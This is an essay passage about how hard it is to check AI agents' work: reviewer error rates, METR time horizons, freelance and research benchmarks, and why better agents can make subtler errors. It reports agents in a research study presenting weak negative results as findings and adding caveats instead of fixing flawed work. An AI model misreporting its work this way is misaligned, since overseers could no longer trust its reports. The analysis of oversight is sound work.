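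Suppose an employer wants to know whether an agent is wrong 5% or 10% of the time. With perfect reviewers, about 180 reports are enough to tell, using the same statistical test as for the strategic adviser. If the reviewers misjudge one report in ten, good or bad, they will reject 14% of the reports from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and 18% from one that is wrong 10% of the time. Those rates are so close that telling them apart takes about 630 reports. At 14 hours each, that is more than four years of work. The employer also has to know how often the reviewers are wrong.

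Even for tasks that a computer can score, nobody has good measurements of very high reliability. METR, the evaluator behind the developer trials, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success but not for 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% figure would need many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort it. Because the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. That is reasonable, but an employer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work also needs to know how long the 99% horizon is.

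An agent could also be reliable on some tasks and not on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks the agent always succeeds on could stop checking those, even though the agent's average success rate is poor.

Predicting which tasks an agent will fail has proved difficult. In one analysis of METR's task suite, GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score and whether the task needed new ideas. The analysis then compared these ratings with how much better or worse four models did than the task's length would predict. Almost none of the features had a clear effect. Tasks that needed only known approaches seemed slightly easier, but on just one of three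 measures. This doesn't refute verifier's law, because every task in the suite has an automatic score, and the ratings may be poor. But it does suggest that employers can't yet reliably tell from a software task whether an agent will fail.

### What has improved since 2025

Agents have improved fast on checkable tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

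Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth look more impressive than it was. The growth from one hour to 27 is less affected because it lies above the 2-to-30-minute range.

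Agents have also improved a great deal at work that people have to judge. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures the share on which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that thirteen months later Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

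| Work | Who or what judges it | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | A program | 1 hour, March 2025 | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's office tasks | Professionals in the same job | 39%, GPT-5 | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 |
| Freelance projects | People comparing it with a professional's work | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Open-ended AI research | Authors of a paper on the same question | None | Both papers rejected, 2026 |

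The middle two rows are evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a program can score the results. Either developers have found ways to train on work that a program can't score, perhaps by using people or other models as judges, or skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. But the tasks in both rows start with a clear request from a client who has already decided what is worth making, and they end with a finished product that a judge can compare with a professional's version.

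Kirgis and colleagues removed that help. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

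The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

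The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Better AI reviewers alone therefore wouldn't have fixed the papers. On these two questions, AI was better at judging a paper than at writing one, which gives some support to Christiano's view that finding flaws is easier than avoiding them.

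According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI in its newer tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so a low score in November 2026 doesn't show that progress has stopped. Epoch AI likewise found that, in its own staff's work, models did best on well-defined tasks and worst at designing experiments.

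### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main evidence on open-ended tasks is the pair of rejected papers. This is good evidence of a gap, but two papers written at about the same time can't show that the gap is growing. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would give a second point for comparison.

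Whether a gap is growing can also depend on the measure. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 24 hours for checkable work and two hours for open-ended work, and both double every four months. After a year, the horizons are 192 hours and 16 hours. The difference has grown from 22 hours to 176, but the ratio is still 12, and open-ended work is still a little over 14 months behind. METR found something like this pattern when it looked beyond software, with similar exponential growth in other domains but very different time horizons.

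Records from inside AI companies give more support for a growing gap, at least between tests and real work. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure that agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents that can do some tasks that take days may therefore still fail more than half of those that take a few hours.

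The same data fit poorly with the simplest version of verifier's law. Code is supposed to be the easiest work to check, yet the agents failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), while they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs. The coding tasks may have been harder, or the engineers may have wanted more than code that passes its tests, as METR's maintainers did.

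In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares such records with forecasts based on METR's measurements. Naam calculates that at 80% success, the forecast time horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. The forecasts extrapolate from models' scores on a general index, which could account for part of the difference. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, these effects are unlikely to explain a factor of 33, and an employer should expect an agent to do much worse on messy work than on METR's tasks.

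On present evidence, agents are considerably worse at open-ended work than at checkable work of the same length, but they are improving at both. Nobody has yet tracked open-ended work for long enough to know whether the gap is widening.

### Why a better agent can be harder to check

A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to find. Developers can most easily train away the errors that a program or a quick look can detect, which leaves a larger share of subtle ones.

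Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 reports. Eighty are obvious, and reviewers catch 95% of them. Twenty are subtle, and reviewers catch 30%. A new version of the agent makes a tenth as many obvious errors and half as many subtle ones.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 82 | 10.6 |
| Detection rate | 82% | 59% |
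| Errors missed per 1,000 reports | 18 | 7.4 |

The reviewers' detection rate falls from 82% to 59%, even though they are as careful as before. They also find about an eighth as many errors for the same effort, so a manager might well decide that review is no longer worth the time. Each report is still safer than before, but if the new agent is so useful that the company orders 3,000 reports instead of 1,000, about 22 errors get through, more than with the old agent.

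These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence for the effect, though curl's maintainers find that better vulnerability reports take longer to assess. The growth in volume is much better documented. OpenAI describes researchers who run several agents at once and produce more code and experiments than before, and Udinmwen reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Carlini's compiler cost 20 cents a line, and at that rate $23,000 would buy 115,000 lines of code a day, far more than anyone could read. Much of the money probably goes on experiments and discarded attempts, but someone still has to decide which results to believe.

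Better agents also take on longer tasks. If checking takes 27% as long as doing, as in OpenAI's study of office work, a one-hour task needs 16 minutes of review and a 27-hour task needs more than seven hours. The ratio is the same, but the reviewer of the longer task has to keep a day's worth of detail in mind, and an early mistake may affect everything after it.

Agents may reduce the number of people who can check their work. People usually learn to judge work by first doing simpler versions of it, and those are the tasks that companies hand to agents first. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". A firm that stops hiring junior analysts saves money at first, but ten years later it may have nobody with the experience to notice that an agent's market forecast rests on the wrong comparison. Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI could also help people learn faster by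 giving them simulated cases to practise on. That would help most in subjects where learners can find out from the simulation whether they were right.
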